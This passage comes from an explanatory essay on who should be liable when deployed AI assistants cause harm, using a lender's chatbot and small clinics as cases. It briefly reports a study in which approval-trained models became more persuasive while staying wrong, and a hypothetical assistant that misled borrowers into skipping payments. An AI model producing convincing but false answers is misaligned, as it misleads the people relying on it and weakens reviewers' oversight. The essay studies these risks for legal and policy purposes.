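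Seeing an AI system's answer first can mislead even experts. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%. Reviewers should therefore judge the random sample without seeing the grader's results.

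Fluent answers can also mislead reviewers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models on human approval made people with limited time more likely to accept wrong answers, but did not make the models more accurate. The lender's reviewers, like the grader, therefore need the loan terms and the software logs beside each conversation.

### Complaints and customers' privacy

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Users posted side-by-side outputs and benchmarks before Anthropic explained what had gone wrong with Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Even so, the complaints lasted six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the three changes reached different groups of users at different times, so the reported symptoms varied widely. The lender should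 link each complaint to the conversation, the date and the model version to see whether seemingly unrelated complaints began at the same time.

A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence. A misled borrower has no reason to complain until the late fee arrives. If one misled borrower in 20 complains, a model that misleads 10 borrowers a month will produce one complaint every two months.

Privacy law limits how freely the lender can read and keep these conversations. In the United States, the federal Safeguards Rule requires lenders that are not banks to restrict access to customer information. They must generally dispose of it within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they have a legal or legitimate business reason to keep it. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months. British and European law requires firms to use no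 more personal data than they need. Some American states require everyone's consent to record certain conversations, so the assistant should tell customers at the start that the lender keeps a record and that staff may read it.

The lender can remove names and account numbers before reviewers see a conversation, but this would also hide cases where the model revealed one customer's details to another. The automated search for account numbers therefore has to run before they are removed.

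### When the alarm sounds

Suppose the reviewers find 13 failures one week, and in six of them the assistant told borrowers they could skip a payment. The logs show that these failures began on Thursday, although the lender had changed nothing. A rate of six in 1,000 suggests that the assistant misled about 280 borrowers over the whole week.

The lender should first stop the harm. It can return to an earlier version of the model if the vendor still offers one, switch to another model it has already tested, or send questions about missed payments to staff. The last option needs planning because 10,000 conversations a month, at six minutes each, would take 1,000 hours, or six or seven full-time employees. Changing the assistant's instructions is faster, as OpenAI found in April 2025, but the lender would have to test the new instructions before relying on them.

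The company then has to find the other borrowers, since the sample contained only six. It can run the grader on every conversation about missed payments since Thursday and have staff check the results. If it reaches borrowers before their payments are due, most will lose nothing. For the rest, it should cancel the late fees and correct any reports to credit agencies.

A lender that discovers it gave false reasons for refusing a loan needs to send a corrected notice. Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in these notices if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it, and requires the lender to correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. The exception covers mechanical, electronic and clerical errors, and a court might not count a reason invented by a model as one of these.

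The vendor needs the inputs, outputs, times and version names to investigate. It may not help unless the contract requires it to. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

The lender's duty to tell a regulator depends on the harm. No general American rule requires it to report a chatbot's wrong answers. If the assistant exposed the unencrypted information of 500 or more customers, the Safeguards Rule would require a lender that is not a bank to notify the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days. Banks must report serious computer security incidents to their regulators within 36 hours. Even where no rule applies, a lender may prefer to tell its regulator about the problem before a customer does.

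The lender should suspend routine deletion as soon as monitoring raises an alarm, and save the logs, instructions, settings, test results and messages to the vendor. It should also send the disputed questions to the same model many times and keep the answers, because the model may be unavailable by the time anyone sues. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models but only hopes to make them publicly available again, and OpenAI offers continued access after shutdown only in some cases. If a vendor gives 60 days' notice of a shutdown, a borrower who consults a lawyer three months later could find that no one outside the developer can still run the model that gave her misleading answers.

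## Whether deployers should carry this duty

The lender in the last two sections can afford thousands of tests, a weekly review and staff to read conversations. A clinic with four doctors may use the same kind of model, owe its patients a stricter duty, and have nobody to do that work. Lawyers, doctors and bankers disagree about whether the clinic should still be responsible for what the model does.

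### The argument for making the deployer answer

The clinic chose to use the assistant and saves money by using it. It knows things the developer does not, such as how many of its patients are elderly and take several medicines. It accepted those patients into its care before it began using the model. A harmed patient knows where the clinic is, but she may never learn which company trained the model. In *Maloney*, Chief Justice Traynor gave several of the same reasons for making a car's owner pay for a mechanic's mistake.

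The European Parliament reasoned in a similar way in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Parliament defined operators to include anyone who benefits from running a system and has some control over its risks, which describes most deployers. The Commission instead proposed a narrower law in 2022 to help claimants prove fault, and withdrew it in 2025.

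Liability also gives deployers a reason to demand better models, and it may help them get what they ask for. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), a report by four trade groups, including one for small banks, followed a meeting with banks, regulators and technology companies. Banks at the meeting found the detailed 2023 federal guidance useful in negotiations because they could cite it when asking vendors for information. Some feared losing that leverage if regulators cut the detail, as the agencies proposed to do four months later.

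### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The main economic argument against the duty comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent such accidents.

Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same assistant. Each year it tells ten patients across all the clinics that they can stop a medicine early, and each suffers harm worth $300,000. The harm totals $3 million a year, an average of $3,000 per clinic. The developer could prevent it by spending $400,000 a year on extra training and testing. Each clinic could prevent its own share for $2,000 a year by testing the assistant and checking its answers.

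Now suppose 50 of the clinics have switched off a setting that sends messages about chest pain to a nurse. The average harm is again $3,000 a year for each of those clinics. A clinic can restore and maintain the setting for $500 a year. The developer does not know which clinics have changed it, so it would have to inspect all 1,000 at $1,500 each.

| | Fault in the model | Fault in its use |
|---|---|---|
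| Clinics with the fault | 1,000 | 50 |
| Harm each year | $3,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost if the developer prevents it | $400,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Cost if the clinics prevent it | $2,000,000 | $25,000 |

If only the clinics are liable for the fault in the model, they will together spend five times as much as the developer would have. They would spend less if each paid the developer $400 to fix it. The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that people who can bargain at no cost will reach the cheapest solution whoever is liable. But 1,000 clinics would have trouble organising such a deal, and each would gain by letting the other 999 pay.

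The answer is the opposite for the fault in use. A developer liable for that fault would pay $150,000 in damages rather than spend $1.5 million on inspections, and the 50 clinics would have no financial reason to restore the setting.

Prevention is rarely complete. If the developer's extra training stopped nine of the ten injuries, the remaining harm would average $300 per clinic, and spending $2,000 to prevent it would make no economic sense for a clinic. Somebody would still have to pay for the tenth injury. All 1,000 clinics could easily afford $300 each, but the clinic whose patient was hurt might be unable to pay $300,000.

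### What small deployers can manage

Small banks have described their situation in more detail than most other deployers have. According to the trade groups' report, these banks have little bargaining power with AI developers, including over audit rights and contractual protection. The groups asked regulators not to criticise a bank for failing to obtain information that no vendor will sell to it.

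The OCC (2025) had already acknowledged that many small banks have less negotiating power as their suppliers merge, and it counted AI among the services concerned. American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked* describes the replies the OCC received, in which the small banks' association complained that providers of core banking systems impose rigid contracts and discourage customers from leaving. The three largest of these providers serve more than 70% of American banks. In *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech*, Pape (2026) reports a survey that found only 58% of small and midsize banks had a right to audit their IT provider.

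These trade groups want lighter supervision, so they have a reason to stress their members' weakness. Fiserv, one of the largest core providers, replied that its size lets it spread development costs over thousands of institutions and give small banks services they could not build. A bank can also replace its AI model more easily than the system that holds its accounts. Revell argues in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations* that small banks could gain control by licensing AI directly. This would remove one company between them and the developer, but they would have to accept the developer's terms and do more of the testing themselves.

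The Medical Protection Society, a British mutual organisation that helps doctors with negligence claims, fears that individual doctors will become "liability sinks", absorbing liability for AI systems that somebody else designed (*Closing the AI liability gap*, 2026). The term also appears in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and Porter, 2024), an article the society helped to fund.

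The society gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a family doctor follows an AI system's advice to raise a 69-year-old woman's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A week later she is in intensive care with internal bleeding. In the other, an AI system finds nothing wrong on a man's chest X-ray. This reassures the radiologist, who also misses the signs of lung cancer, and the man is diagnosed six months late. The society thinks the developer should share liability with the doctor in both cases. It also points out that a doctor who rejects a system's advice could face a claim if the advice was right.

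The society has a financial interest in moving claims from doctors to developers, and its cases don't show how often doctors will lose. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor who reasonably relied on the system may not be negligent. A non-delegable duty could even protect a hospital doctor, because the patient could claim against the hospital without accusing the doctor of anything.

The duty offers less protection to clinicians who own their practices. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of an English dental practice owed a non-delegable duty to a patient treated by self-employed dentists. If such an owner bought a diagnostic model, they would be both the clinician and the deployer.

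### Whether insurance covers AI

Insurance could turn a clinic's small chance of a $300,000 loss into a yearly premium. But insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI under ordinary policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three exclusions that Verisk drafted for American general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products or completed work.

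General liability insurance normally covers a tenant's fall. But if a tenant fell after the landlord's AI agent closed a complaint about a loose stair rail, the insurer could argue under the broadest exclusion that the fall arose out of generative AI. The landlord could answer that it arose out of the loose rail. No leading case has settled how courts will read these exclusions.

The insurer Berkley has written an even wider exclusion for other policies, including those that cover professional mistakes. It applies to any use of AI and to a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI.

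Nobody knows how many policies contain such exclusions. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the company's standard wording could not say how many insurers had adopted it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional policies, and that most policyholders had not checked for them. Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover it, but *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this silence could lead to disputed claims.

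Other insurers see AI risk as a chance to sell new policies. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small American businesses that use AI agents (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It covers the firm's own losses, and claims against it by others, when an AI tool exceeds its authority, gives inaccurate or unsafe answers, changes its behaviour over time or discriminates. A small deployer would struggle to test for many of these faults. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state guarantee funds will not pay claims if the insurer fails.

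### Is it fair to impose a duty that nobody can perform?

Critics of the duty can object that the law should not require the impossible. A clinic cannot find a fault that shows up only in the developer's training records.

But a non-delegable duty does not require the clinic to find every fault. On the narrow reading of *Woodland*, reasonable care by the vendor satisfies the duty, and the vendor can take that care even if the clinic cannot. A vendor that refused to spend $400,000 to prevent $3 million of injuries would probably be careless. The clinic would then have to compensate the patient, just as the driver in *Maloney* had to pay for her mechanic's mistake.

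The legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended this kind of responsibility in 1988 by comparing it to a bet. People take the credit when their choices turn out well, so they should bear the losses when they turn out badly, if they can expect to win more than they lose overall. A large hospital that saves millions with a triage model can accept that bet, but a clinic that saves $5,000 a year and risks a $300,000 judgment can accept it only with insurance.

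This defence justifies compensation but not punishment. Fining the clinic or suspending a doctor over a fault that neither could have found would not help the patient. Penalties should depend on what the clinic or doctor did wrong, as they do for senior managers at British banks.

The duty is also harder to defend if the cost never reaches the company that can fix the model. Suppose each clinic pays the developer $400 a month, and the contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months' fees. The ten clinics whose patients were hurt owe $3 million in total but can recover at most $4,800 each, so the developer pays no more than $48,000, or 1.6% of the harm. Unless patients can sue the developer directly, liability gives it no reason to spend $400,000 on a fix, and ten more patients will suffer the same harm next year.

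The risk of losing customers might give the developer more reason to fix the fault. If 100 clinics left, the developer would lose $480,000 a year in fees, which is more than the fix would cost. But 990 of the clinics have had no injury and may never hear about the fault.

The other ten have each seen one wrong answer and may not know it was part of a pattern. Without an indemnity, a clinic could spend more than the $4,800 at stake on its first expert report about whether the developer was careless. If the clinic has no insurance and cannot pay $300,000, it may close, and the patient will get only part of her money.

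The duty therefore works well for patients when the deployer can pay or has insurance. It does little to improve models while contracts and missing evidence keep the deployer from passing the cost on to the developer. A legislature could change who is liable, who does the testing or who must have insurance.

### A direct duty on developers

The Medical Protection Society wants Parliament to make developers strictly liable for defective AI, along the lines of the new EU Product Liability Directive. A developer that faced the whole $3 million in claims would have good reason to spend $400,000 on prevention. The directive also stops a producer from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, so a cap a clinic had accepted would not reduce the patient's claim.

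The society expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 because of its post-Brexit arrangements. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim that a patient in Birmingham lacks. In June, the society saw no sign that the government planned similar legislation for the rest of the UK.

Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, is more cautious about strict liability and draws on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's account of negligence law. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of being sued gives developers less reason to investigate their models' risks and publish what they find. This particularly affects deployers, who rely on those findings when they choose a model. He would keep negligence liability, with his malfunction doctrine to help claimants prove it, but also wants the government or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

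A developer's duty would do little about the 50 clinics that switched off the chest pain setting, so the clinics would still need a duty of their own.

### Joint liability

Under joint liability, a patient could recover the full $300,000 from either the clinic or the developer, and the two would then divide the cost. California's employment rules already allow claims against both an employer and the vendor that screens its applicants. The Medical Protection Society's view of the X-ray case also tends to support joint liability.

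This arrangement suits patients best, because they need only one defendant who can pay. But a clinic would still bear the whole cost if the developer was insolvent, and a developer would have to pay for the clinic's mistakes if the clinic was insolvent. A liability cap in their contract could also prevent the clinic from recovering the developer's share. Legislators could make such caps void for physical injuries, much as Colorado has done with contract terms that protect a company from paying for its own part in discrimination.

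### Shared testing

If the 1,000 clinics together paid $200,000 for one thorough test of the assistant, each would pay $200 instead of $2,000. Trade groups for American banks support a similar scheme, which the FDIC is helping to plan. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) explains that many banks now ask the same vendors for the same information and review the same controls. The American Bankers Association has also asked regulators to support common AI standards that would cover bias testing and performance monitoring.

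A shared test would not detect that 50 clinics have switched off a setting. Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, expects certification to miss this kind of risk. The clinics would also remain liable for any fault the test missed, unless the certifier agreed to share the cost.

### Compulsory insurance

British law already combines liability for other people's mistakes with compulsory insurance. In 1969, Parliament made employers liable for defective equipment and required most of them to insure against claims by their staff. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have required operators of high-risk AI to have insurance.

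An insurer could also solve part of the evidence problem. If it covered half of the 1,000 clinics, it would expect to see about five of the ten injuries each year. It could recognise the pattern and pay for one good expert. It could then press the developer to fix the model, or charge more to clinics that kept using it.

However, requiring clinics to buy insurance does not ensure that insurers will offer it at a price clinics can afford, and many insurers are currently trying to avoid this risk. An insurer that pays a clinic's claim also normally takes over only the clinic's own rights against the developer. If the clinic agreed to cap the developer's liability at $4,800, the insurer can recover no more than that under the contract.

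### Not deploying the model

A clinic that cannot test a model, insure against its faults or pay for the harm it causes can decide not to use it. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 why liability rules affect this decision. If a firm has to pay only when it is careless, it can ignore the harm that remains after it has taken care. Liability for all harm makes the firm count it. If a model saves a clinic $2,500 a year but causes harm averaging $3,000 a year even when the clinic is careful, the clinic should not use it, and having to pay for that harm gives it a financial reason not to.

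The Medical Protection Society came close to recommending this for some products in Ireland. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026), the Medical Protection Society wanted official guidance either to address liability or to advise clinics against contracts that absolve AI providers of liability. A clinic that also refused every contract with a low liability cap could not accept the standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

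Refusing to use an assistant can also harm patients, but clinics tend not to be held liable for that harm. A patient whose message goes unanswered for three days may come to harm, but she is unlikely to sue the clinic for failing to buy an assistant. The society itself wants doctors to adopt AI faster, once the law protects them.

Some deployers may not get to choose the AI they deploy. In *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, McKenzie (2026) warns that banks are becoming accountable for AI systems that they did not design and cannot see into. PYMNTS (2026) adds in *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* that fees and technical difficulties can make it impractical for a small bank to leave a core provider. A clinic could face the same problem if the company that holds its patients' records added a model to the software and offered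 no way to turn it off.
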